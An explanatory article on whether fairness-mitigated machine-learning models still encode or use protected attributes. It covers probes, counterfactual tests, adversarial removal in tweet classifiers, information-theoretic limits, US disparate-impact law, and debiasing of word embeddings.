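# Whether fairness-mitigated models still depend on protected attributes, and how residual dependence is detected

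## What it means for a model to depend on a protected attribute

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that a decision is not supposed to depend on. Lenders, employers and hospitals use machine-learning models to score loan applications, rank résumés and read X-rays. Developers can change a model to reduce unfair treatment based on a protected attribute. Researchers call this change a mitigation and the resulting model fairness-mitigated. A mitigated model usually passes the test its developers had in mind, but it may still depend on the attribute in some other way. Whether it does varies with the definition of "depend".

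Deleting a protected attribute from the inputs rarely stops a model from depending on it, because other inputs correlate with the attribute. A postcode or college name, for example, can be a proxy, an input from which the attribute can be inferred. Ordinary writing also contains many proxies. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) cite many earlier studies that predicted an author's age, race or gender from text alone. A credit model that uses applicants' own writing may therefore depend on race even if the lender has no record of it.

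Developers can act at five points:

- Data: they rebalance, reweight or relabel the training records.
- Training: they add a penalty to the objective, as in adversarial training, where a second network tries to predict the attribute from the model's internals and the model pays a cost whenever that network succeeds.
- Representation: they edit the numbers that a finished model computes internally, for instance to erase one concept.
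- Output: they adjust scores or cut-offs after the model has run, sometimes separately for each group.
- Prompt: they tell a language model, in words, to disregard race or sex.

### Encoding, use and disparity

"The model depends on race" can mean three different things, which are easier to tell apart if we split the classifier into two parts, as Elazar and Goldberg do. An encoder turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called the representation, and a second component $c$ computes the decision $c(h(x))$ from that list.

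A model encodes a protected attribute when the attribute can be recovered from its representation $h(x)$. Elazar and Goldberg say the attribute has "leaked" if a newly trained classifier can predict it from the representation with better than chance accuracy, and is "guarded" if no such classifier can be trained. A model can encode the attribute even if the component $c$ does not use it.

A model uses a protected attribute when changing the attribute, or the model's internal representation of it, changes the output. This definition is causal, and it also covers models that infer the group from proxies such as name or postcode, because changing the proxy then changes the output.

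Disparity means that outcomes or error rates differ between groups. It is a property of a set of decisions, and it can arise even when the model has no access to group membership. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018), a workshop report, gives an example from college admissions. If students in the majority hire SAT tutors, take the test several times and report only their best score, while students in the minority do none of this, the same score will predict different college results in the two groups. A classifier that minimises overall error will fit the majority because it has more students, and will make more mistakes about the minority.

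Residual dependence is encoding or use of a protected attribute that remains after mitigation. A disparity is a reason to look for it, but doesn't prove use, as the SAT classifier shows. The absence of a disparity doesn't rule out use either.

### Two measures of disparity

Write $D=1$ for a favourable decision, $Z$ for the person's group and $Y=1$ for a person who is in fact qualified. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

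$$\text{gap} = \left|\,P(D=1 \mid Z=A) - P(D=1 \mid Z=B)\,\right|$$

A model satisfies demographic parity when the gap is zero. Qualification appears nowhere in the formula. Equal opportunity brings it in, by comparing only the qualified members of each group:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, Z=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, Z=B)$$

A stricter condition, equalised odds, demands the same equality among the unqualified as well.

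Chouldechova and Roth class all of these as statistical definitions of fairness. These definitions are practical because anyone with the decisions and the group labels can check them, and they require no assumptions about the data. However, they provide guarantees only for the average member of a group. For example, a lender could reach a parity gap of zero by approving the right number of people in group B and picking them by lottery.

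The definitions also conflict. Chouldechova and Roth report a theorem, which two research teams proved separately, that outside trivial cases no classifier can equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive value (the share of approved people who are qualified) across groups all at once. So a developer has to choose a metric, and a model that meets it may still fail another.

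Another weakness of equal opportunity is that it is computed from recorded values of $Y$, so it inherits any errors in them. Data for predicting who will reoffend, for example, contain arrests rather than crimes, and there is reason to think that police arrest more people in the minority populations they patrol more heavily.

Researchers have tried to protect individuals more directly by requiring a model to treat similar people similarly. But someone must first decide which people count as similar for the task, which requires solving most of the fairness problem.

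### Probes, counterfactual tests and interventions

Disparity needs only a count of decisions. Encoding and use need tools of their own.

To measure encoding, an auditor trains a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the protected attribute from a model's representation. Elazar and Goldberg, who call the probe an attacker, train the main model first. They then run its encoder on text from people whose attribute they know, and train the probe on the resulting vectors without giving it the original text. If the probe beats chance on new examples, the model encodes the attribute. A chance-level score means only that this type of probe, trained on this much data, did not detect the attribute. A larger or differently built probe might still succeed.

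A counterfactual test measures whether a model uses a protected attribute. The auditor prepares two inputs that differ only in the attribute or in a signal of it, such as a first name, and compares the outputs. Because the two applicants are otherwise the same, the auditor doesn't have to decide which applicants count as similar. The test is also black-box, meaning it needs only inputs and outputs, so an outsider can run it on a commercial product. However, it covers only the signals the auditor changes. A résumé with a new first name still has the old postcode, college and phrasing. A name can also suggest a person's age or social class, so the pair may differ in more ways than the auditor intended.

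An internal intervention also measures use. An auditor with white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, overwrites or deletes the part of the representation that carries the attribute, or adds a direction that strengthens it. The auditor then runs the rest of the model as usual and checks whether the output changes. Because the edit acts on whatever the model has inferred about the group, it can expose dependence on proxies that nobody thought to swap. The result is only as reliable as the edit, which has to change the information about the group and nothing else.

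### Three models and the same 200 applicants

Groups A and B each send 100 applicants to a lender. In group A 50 are qualified, and in group B 30 are.

Model 1 approves all qualified applicants and no one else. Its input does not include the applicant's group, and it represents each applicant as a single number, 1 if qualified and 0 if not.

Model 2 approves 40 people in each group. It scores applicants so that every qualified applicant ranks above every unqualified one, keeps each applicant's group alongside the score, and applies a higher cut-off to group A than to group B.

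Model 3 makes the same decisions as model 1, but its representation contains two numbers, qualification $q$ and group $g$. The model outputs $1 \cdot q + 0 \cdot g$, so $g$ does not affect the output.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and in B | 50 and 30 | 40 and 40 | 50 and 30 |
| Demographic parity gap | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |
| Approval rate among the qualified, A and B | 100% and 100% | 80% and 100% | 100% and 100% |
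| Best possible probe for the group | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Decisions that change if the group changes | 0 | at least 20 | 0 |

Model 2 is the only one of the three that uses the group, but an auditor who looked only at the parity gap would pass it and fail the other two. It turns away ten qualified people in A whom it would approve in B, and it approves ten unqualified people in B whom it would turn away in A. The decision would also change with group for anyone else whose score falls between the two cut-offs, so 20 is the minimum number of people affected. Model 2 also fails equal opportunity by 20 points, while models 1 and 3 satisfy it.

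Model 3 would alarm an auditor who relied on probes, since a probe recovers the group every time. But a counterfactual test detects no use of the group, and neither does an intervention, since overwriting $g$ with the other group's value changes no decisions. These results apply only to the current output layer. If a developer later retrains that layer for another product, it could start using the group, because nothing keeps the weight on $g$ at zero.

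The probe scores 60% in model 1's column, even though model 1 has no record of the group, because qualification is a weak proxy for it. A probe that guesses A for every qualified applicant and B for every other one correctly classifies 50 people in A and 70 in B, or 120 of the 200. Elazar and Goldberg had the same problem when they built datasets in which the task label and the protected attribute were correlated. A probe could have scored well just by predicting the task label, so they trained and tested it on data in which the two were balanced. With that correction, the probe's accuracy on model 1 falls to 50%.

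Interventions can also mislead an auditor. In model 1, the direction that best predicts the group represents qualification. If the auditor edits that direction, the decisions will flip, and the auditor may wrongly report that the model uses the group.

### What independence guarantees

One link between encoding and disparity holds without exception. Suppose that the representation $H$ is statistically independent of the group, so that its values have the same distribution in A as in B. Any yes-or-no decision computed from $H$ amounts to approving the people whose representation falls in some set $S$. Independence means that the same share of each group falls in $S$, whichever set it is:

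$$P(D=1 \mid Z=A) = P(H \in S \mid Z=A) = P(H \in S \mid Z=B) = P(D=1 \mid Z=B)$$

Every decision computed from the representation therefore has demographic parity, as long as later stages receive no other information about the group. When independence holds only approximately, the difference between the groups' decision rates is at most the total variation distance between their distributions of representations. Independence is preserved under further processing, whereas Chouldechova and Roth describe research showing that a combination of components that are each fair by some statistical definition often satisfies no fairness definition.

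Parity in one decision does not make the representation independent of the group. Model 2 has a gap of zero, yet a probe can predict the group perfectly from its representation. Another decision computed from the same representation, such as "approve everyone in A and nobody in B", would have a gap of 100 points. Parity in every possible decision would imply independence, but developers test the decision they plan to deploy.

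Independence alone guarantees parity, but not equal opportunity or equalised odds. Elazar and Goldberg state that a guarded classifier guarantees all three in their setup, where task labels and protected attributes are balanced. Model 2's final answer, approve or refuse, can be treated as a one-number representation. It is independent of the group, since 40% of each group is approved, yet the approval rates among the qualified are 80% and 100%. The model used the group earlier in the computation, to set the cut-off. A probe on the final answer would score at chance and miss this, while a counterfactual test would catch it. Where an auditor places the probe therefore matters as much as how good the probe is.

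Independence also limits accuracy wherever qualification rates differ. If a lender approves $n$ people in each group, it must misjudge at least $|n-50|$ applicants in A and $|n-30|$ in B, a total of at least 20 for any $n$. Model 2 makes exactly 20 mistakes, the fewest possible under parity for these applicants. An accurate model of groups with unequal rates will always encode something about the group, so a probe that predicts the group better than chance is not, by itself, evidence that a mitigation has failed.

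### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, which corresponds roughly to use. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without adequate justification, so a claim starts with evidence of disparity. Model 2 is open to a disparate treatment claim even though its gap is zero. Model 1 is open to a disparate impact claim, and the natural defense is that it approves everyone who is qualified and no one else. Encoding the attribute without using it, as model 3 does, does not strengthen either claim.

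In employment law, disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Supreme Court held that an employer could not require a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test when neither was significantly related to doing the job and both shut out Black applicants, whatever the employer's intent. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer does, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

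The statute remains in force, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. President Trump told agencies to deprioritise it in April 2025 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department went further. Its Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), calls the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines unconstitutional and would confine liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion binds no court, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it neither amends Title VII nor ends private or state-law claims.

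The opinion's main argument is, in effect, that disparate impact liability pushes employers from model 1 towards model 2. Its example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that even race-neutral steps count as intentional discrimination when they are meant to alter racial balance. On that reasoning, a developer who retrains a model to close a racial gap could face a claim even if the finished model does not use race.

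Burrows (2026), who chaired the employment commission until 2025, replies in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law forbids only unjustified impact, so employers can still apply requirements that are truly job-related. This reply works well for model 1, which measures qualification perfectly. It is less helpful to employers who can't show what their screening models measure, and they are the ones most tempted to adjust the numbers by group.

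Credit regulation has moved further from disparate impact than employment regulation. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its lending regulation and declared that the federal credit discrimination statute does not recognise disparate impact, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over this on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, repeating the argument that such rules force lenders into race-conscious choices, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

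For now, a 20-point gap has different legal consequences for employers and lenders. Workers can still sue an employer under Title VII, while a lender's exposure depends on the state and on pending litigation. Disparate treatment remains unlawful in both fields, though what counts as disparate treatment may also change. In October 2026 the Supreme Court took up a dispute over admissions to selective middle schools in Maryland. The justices will decide whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination, according to *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026).

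## Tweet classifiers trained to hide the author's race, sex and age

Because ordinary writing contains many proxies for the author's race, sex and age, some developers use adversarial training to remove information about these attributes from a text classifier's representation. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg applied this method to tweet classifiers, then trained new probes to check whether it had worked.

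### How adversarial training works

The usual method for hiding these attributes was designed for a different problem. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) wanted an image classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another, such as photographs. They trained it to make its representations of the two kinds as similar as possible. The same procedure becomes a fairness mitigation if we replace the two kinds of picture with two groups of people.

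Three networks train together: the encoder $h$, the task classifier $c$ and the adversary. From a tweet's representation $h(x)$, the classifier predicts the task label $y$ and the adversary predicts the protected attribute $z$. Each training step goes like this:

1. The encoder computes $h(x)$ for a batch of tweets, and the classifier and the adversary each make a prediction.
2. The software computes two losses, which measure how wrong the predictions are: $L_y$ for the task and $L_z$ for the attribute.
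3. It adjusts the classifier to lower $L_y$ and the adversary to lower $L_z$.
4. It adjusts the encoder to lower $L_y$ and to raise $L_z$.

If $\theta$ stands for the encoder's weights and $\mu$ for the size of the step, the last adjustment is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the adversary influences the encoder, with zero meaning no influence. The sign in front of $\lambda$ is minus because with a plus sign the encoder would learn to make the groups easier to tell apart.

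Standard training software lowers every loss, but here the encoder has to raise the adversary's loss. Ganin and Lempitsky solve this by placing a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. When data flows forward, the layer passes $h(x)$ on unchanged. When the software works backwards to compute how each weight affected the loss, the layer multiplies the adversary's signal by $-\lambda$ before it reaches the encoder. The adversary therefore trains normally, while the reversed signal trains the encoder to make the adversary less accurate. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the other two networks.

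### An adversary that reads only the output

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the adversary the model's output score instead of its representation. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. For equalised odds, it also receives the true label, so the score helps it only if the score contains information about the group that the label doesn't. They prove that demographic parity holds if even the best possible adversary predicts the group no better with the score than without it.

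They tested the method on US census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates of the two sexes nearly converged:

| | Women, before and after | Men, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% and 6.5% | 9.2% and 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% and 44.6% | 36.7% and 43.5% |

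The gap in false negatives closed almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men.

The hidden layers may still encode the attribute, since this adversary has no access to them. Adversarial training can even make a model use the attribute. In a toy example, Zhang and colleagues gave a model two inputs: the protected attribute $r$, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement $u$ that averages one point higher when $r$ is 1. Ordinary training produced a score based on $0.7u + 0.7r$. Adversarial training produced one based on $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$. Because $u - r$ has the same distribution in both groups, the new model satisfies demographic parity, but it does this by subtracting points from everyone in group 1. Model 2 in the lending example reached parity the same way, and a counterfactual test that changed only $r$ would reveal this dependence on $r$.

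### What the tweet classifiers encoded

Elazar and Goldberg would have preferred to study hiring or credit but found no suitable public data, so they chose two harmless tasks. For the sentiment task, they collected tweets with happy or sad emojis, deleted the emojis and trained a model to predict which kind each tweet had contained. For the mention task, they deleted the names of other users from tweets and trained a model to predict whether each tweet had contained one.

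The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Its creators had estimated race from each user's location and choice of words. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets labeled with more than 80% confidence and treated African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and white authors. The "race" label is therefore largely a dialect label, and Elazar and Goldberg describe it as an extreme case in which language predicts the attribute very well. The labels for sex (which they call gender) and age came from a second dataset of 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Its annotators had consulted the users' LinkedIn profiles.

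Each training set had about 160,000 tweets, with another 10,000 for testing. In the balanced version, half the tweets in each task class came from each group, so knowing the group did not help with the task, and guessing the group gave 50% accuracy. The encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word and updates a running summary. The classifier and the adversary were small networks with one hidden layer each.

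The unmitigated models encoded all three attributes even when those attributes did not help them predict the label. A probe recovered race from the balanced sentiment model with 64.5% accuracy and from the mention model with 71.5%. The researchers also built unbalanced versions, in which one group wrote 80% of the tweets in one class and 20% in the other. Race then helped to predict sentiment, and the sentiment model's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 79.5%. The probe's accuracy on race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%.

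The problem extended beyond the small models built for the experiment to DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. A probe recovered race from DeepMoji's encodings with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than the 83.9% that Elazar and Goldberg got from a network trained on the text specifically to predict race.

They then repeated the training with an adversary. Its accuracy soon dropped to around 50% and stayed there, so a developer watching it would have concluded that the attribute was gone. But when they froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets, it did better than chance every time:

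| Task and attribute (balanced data) | Probe before mitigation | Probe after mitigation | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% and 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% and 81.5% |
| Mention, sex | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% and 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% and 72.5% |

Mitigation reduced the probe's margin above 50% accuracy for race by 59% in the sentiment model but only 39% in the mention model. It reduced the margin by 22% for age and 16% for sex.

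An average of 56.0% can also hide large differences between tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment ten times from different random starting points and trained a probe on each result. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of those, or 82%. The mitigation had worked much less well for the people who wrote these tweets than it did on average. Some of the tweets contained dialect words such as "Naw", while others were unremarkable, such as a complaint about Spanish homework.

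These results are evidence that the representations encode protected attributes. The researchers did not alter the race information in a representation to see whether the predicted sentiment changed, so the experiments do not show whether the classifiers used it. However, a probe that is right 63.1% of the time could serve as a decision rule, so the mention model's representation cannot guarantee parity in later decisions.

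### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

To test whether the adversary was too weak, Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varied $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 5, and trained up to ten adversaries at once from different random starting points.

In the sentiment model, enlarging the adversary never brought the probe's accuracy on race below the original 56.0%. It helped with sex, lowering the probe's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4% at 8,000 units. For age, 500 units worked best, and 5,000 left more of the signal than the standard adversary did. Raising $\lambda$ helped with sex and age but not with race, and at $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment model stopped learning its task. Using five adversaries gave the best result for race, 54.8%, while two did worse than one. With ten, the model could not learn the task.

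Race was harder to hide in the unbalanced data. Training with one adversary lowered the probe's accuracy on race from 73.5% to 60.6%, and training with five lowered it to 58.6%, but a single larger adversary left more race information than one of the standard size. The results did not improve with deeper adversaries, periodic restarts, or training the adversary for several rounds before it could affect the encoder.

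So stronger adversaries can help, but a developer can only find out which setting works by running a separate probe. Adversarial training can also be unstable. Orgad and Belinkov (2022) tried it early in their work on *BLIND*, whose experiments include sentiment classification on the same tweet corpus, and abandoned it as "highly unstable and impractical".

### Why an adversary at chance proves little

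The adversary's accuracy during training can be near chance even when the representation fully reveals the protected attribute, because the encoder keeps changing while the adversary learns. Suppose the representation is a single number, +1 for group A and −1 for group B. The adversary learns to predict A when the number is positive. The encoder can raise the adversary's loss most quickly by swapping the signs, which makes every prediction wrong. The adversary relearns, the encoder swaps the signs again, and the adversary's accuracy averages about 50% over the whole run. Yet a new probe trained on any frozen version of the representation would score 100%.

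A real encoder can adjust hundreds of numbers and would rarely flip them all at once, but Step 4 still rewards it for making the adversary wrong, whether or not the information is removed. An adversary that was wrong about every tweet would have the highest loss, yet anyone could recover the group by reversing its answers.

The inventors of these methods knew about the gap. Ganin and Lempitsky note that the adversary's loss measures how different the two groups' representations are only if the adversary is optimal for the current encoder, and that the representations change constantly during training. The proof by Zhang and colleagues also holds only if the adversary is optimal, and they concede that convergence is hard to guarantee and that the training is "often touchy". A probe avoids this problem because it trains on a fixed encoder for as long as necessary.

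To find where the remaining information was, Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between the leakiest and the best-protected encoder. Probes could predict race with 59.3% accuracy from the protected LSTM with the leaky word vectors, and with 67.8% accuracy from the leaky LSTM with the protected word vectors, so most of the leak came from how the network combined words. Rare words also contributed. Tweets whose authors' race the probes consistently identified contained significantly rarer words than tweets on which the probes were evenly split. The researchers attribute this to rare words appearing too seldom in training for their vectors to receive enough corrections.

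### Do the probes work on new tweets?

A probe can also overstate how much a representation reveals about an attribute, because it uses any pattern that links the two, including coincidences in one batch of data. Such coincidences are more likely in the data on sex and age, because the 160,000 tweets reflect the interests and habits of only 436 people. If several of the younger users happened to follow the same football club, the club's name would predict youth in this sample and perhaps nowhere else.

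Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, tested for this. Elazar was one of the five authors. They rebuilt the mention models for sex and age, trained probes on the original dataset and applied those probes to other text:

| Probe accuracy on | Sex, without and with adversary | Age, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, new authors | 56.8% and 53.7% | 67.9% and 53.5% |
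| 100 other Twitter authors | 50.9% and 52.6% | not tested |
| Another Twitter dataset | 51.6% and 50.7% | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.9% and 50.0% | 50.6% and 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 50.4% and 49.3% | 51.0% and 50.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% and 48.3% | 50.3% and 50.2% |

Outside the original dataset, the probes' accuracy mostly fell to chance, even for models trained without an adversary. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on correlations specific to the sample, and that these correlations would not bias the model's decisions on new data. They add that their results don't settle whether adversarial training works.

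Their conclusion is somewhat too strong. Accuracy in the first row was significantly above chance even though the probes had never seen those authors, so the probes had learned more than individual users' quirks. The 55.1% for age on blogs is another exception. Also, applying an old probe to new text only tests whether the same pattern carries over, which is relevant to a classifier that stays fixed after deployment. Hotel reviews could encode age in a different pattern, which only a probe trained on reviews would detect. That possibility also matters to a developer who reuses the encoder for another product.

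Barrett and colleagues did not test race, but Elazar and Goldberg had already run a check for race and sentiment on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The probe reached 59.7%, higher than the 56.0% on the original test tweets. The sample is too large for sampling error to explain the result, and because the tweets were new, the result can't be explained by the encoder revealing race only for tweets it was trained on. The new tweets came from the same corpus and had the same dialect-based labels, though, so the check does not extend to other kinds of text.

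There is therefore good evidence that the mitigated sentiment model still encoded race, at least in the form of dialect, across this corpus. For sex and age, the evidence points to a small residual signal among similar Twitter users, and the original figures of 58.5% and 57.3% shouldn't be quoted as general facts about the models.

### When the label and the attribute go together

Better training could in principle have removed everything from the balanced tweets. Where the task label and the protected attribute are strongly linked, there is a limit that no method can beat. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, derive it using two quantities. Mutual information, $I(R;Y)$, is the amount that a representation $R$ reveals about the label $Y$, and is zero when the two are independent. Conditional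 entropy, $H(Y|Z)$, is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows the protected attribute $Z$. The limit is

$$I(R;Y) \le I(R;Z) + H(Y|Z)$$

A short proof starts from the fact that a representation reveals at least as much about the pair $(Y,Z)$ as about $Y$ alone. The chain rule then splits that amount in two:

$$I(R;Y) \le I(R;Y,Z) = I(R;Z) + I(R;Y|Z) \le I(R;Z) + H(Y|Z)$$

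The last step holds because a representation cannot resolve more uncertainty about the label than there is.

If a developer removes the attribute completely, $I(R;Z)$ is zero and the representation can carry at most $H(Y|Z)$ bits of information about the task label. In the balanced tweets this limit is one bit, which is all the information in a yes-or-no label, so it does not explain the leaks that Elazar and Goldberg found there. The limit falls to 0.72 bits with an 80/20 split and 0.29 with a 95/5 split. If the attribute determines the label, the limit is zero, and a representation without the attribute is useless for the task.

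Demographic parity also limits accuracy, because the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels. This is why the lender in the earlier example had to make 20 mistakes. With an 80/20 split the difference is 60 points, so a classifier with parity can be right at most 70% of the time when the groups are equal in size. The unbalanced sentiment model with one adversary had an accuracy of 76.8%. If its test tweets had the same 80/20 split, that accuracy is enough to prove that its representation still encoded race.

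Li and colleagues tested six existing mitigation methods on training data in which the protected attribute perfectly predicted the label. They trained models to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs after removing every blond man and every woman without blond hair from the training set. The methods made little difference. The estimated information about sex in the representation was 0.57 without mitigation and at least 0.55 with it. On census records treated the same way, the estimate was 0.69 with all six methods, which is the maximum for an evenly split attribute. As the researchers put the missing cases back, each method started to work only once the link between attribute and label had weakened past a certain point.

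Links this strong occur outside experiments. In the same collection of photographs, 66% of women wear heavy makeup but only 0.28% of men do. Small medical datasets are especially prone to such links, because a few dozen patients can easily differ in age as well as in diagnosis.

### Adversarial removal in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use the method. A survey of speech technology, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), calls a simple gradient-reversal layer the foundational strategy for adversarial removal. It also notes that the standard layer applies the same pressure to every moment of a recording and can leave cues that are concentrated in a few moments, a weakness much like the rare-word problem. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) adds gradient reversal to RoBERTa, a widely used language model, and describes the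 resulting representations as "demographically invariant". The training is designed to produce that invariance, but as the tweet experiments showed, only a separate test can establish it.

Protected attributes are still hard to remove from newer and larger models. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports adversarial training of a language model that summarises health records. Training with a two-layer adversary reduced a probe's accuracy in recovering the patient's recorded gender only from 76.9% to 70.0%, while summary quality stayed about the same. The probe was a logistic regression, a simpler model than the adversary, so much of the remaining gender information was easy to recover, and the adversary's lack of capacity cannot explain why it remained.

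Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, find that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information, and they question whether developers should want to remove it. In their experiments on tables of personal records, they instead used fair normalising flows, which do remove most of it. On the census income data, the probes' score for recovering the protected attribute fell from 0.93 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The parity gap shrank from 40 points to 4, but the gap in equalised odds grew from 28 points to 40. The model's score for ranking people by income fell from 0.89 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

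This is the same trade-off as in the lending example. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies reported benefits from adversarial training because it had not removed all information about the protected attribute. They also tried matching representations only among people with the same true label, which is similar to Zhang and colleagues' method of showing the adversary the label. The gap in equalised odds then fell to 8 points and the ranking score rose back to 0.86. Probes could still predict the attribute, with a score of 0.62, as expected when groups have different base rates.

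A leftover signal of the protected attribute also does not necessarily affect a model's decisions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) found that image classifiers trained on balanced data encoded the attribute about as strongly as deliberately biased ones, but the balanced-data classifiers performed much better for the worst-off group. Deleting the attribute's direction from the biased classifiers' representations did not change their classification performance.

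## Removing gender from word vectors and biographies

Adversarial training changes the whole network and can fail even when the adversary predicts the protected attribute no better than chance. Concept erasure instead edits the representations a network produces, so that a chosen class of probes can no longer recover the attribute. The edit is usually simple linear algebra that takes little compute, and for some edits researchers can prove what a probe will be unable to recover. Most tests of concept erasure concern gender, first in word vectors and then in vectors for whole biographies.

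### Subtracting the gender direction

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word. Software computes it from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", which lets software solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-number vectors trained on Google News articles. The title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, is one of the analogies that this arithmetic produced.

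To locate gender in the vectors, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "woman" and "man", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The gender direction $g$, scaled to length 1, is the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among the ten differences. The gender component of a word with vector $w$ is $w \cdot g$. Its average size across 327 occupation words was 0.08, on a scale where 1 would mean that the word's vector points exactly along $g$.

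Their mitigation, hard debiasing, starts with a list of words that have a gender by definition, such as "queen" and "father". Every other word loses its gender component, and the software rescales what is left to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along $g$. "Babysit" is then equally close to both.

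After debiasing, the gender component of every neutral word is exactly zero. To test whether people would notice the difference, the researchers generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked ten crowd workers whether each one reflected a stereotype. At least half the workers said it did in 19% of cases before debiasing and 6% after. For example, the original vectors completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", while the debiased vectors gave "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

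Bolukbasi and colleagues also described a form of bias that this definition misses, which they called indirect bias. In the original vectors, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. Deleting every explicitly gendered word from the vocabulary would not change this. After debiasing, "receptionist" and "waitress" dropped down the list of occupations nearest to "softball" and "infielder" rose, but the researchers had no ground truth for measuring the improvement.

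### What was left in the word vectors

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the hard-debiased vectors and gender-neutral GloVe for remaining gender information. Zhao and colleagues had trained gender-neutral GloVe in 2018 to concentrate gender information in the last coordinate, which a user could then discard. Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by definition and labelled each remaining word male or female by its position between "he" and "she" in the original vectors. They then tried to recover that label from the debiased vectors.

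"Lipstick on a Pig" used a clustering algorithm to sort the debiased vectors of the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups, without the gender labels. The groups matched gender almost as well as they had before debiasing. The paper then counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours were labelled male and correlated that count with the word's original gender component, both for the whole vocabulary and for a list of professions. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Finally, the paper trained a nonlinear classifier to predict gender from the vectors of 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others.

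| Test | Hard debiasing, before and after | GloVe, standard and gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% and 92.5% | 100% and 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 and 0.686 | 0.773 and 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 and 0.606 | 0.820 and 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy on unseen words | 98.25% and 88.88% | 98.65% and 96.53% |

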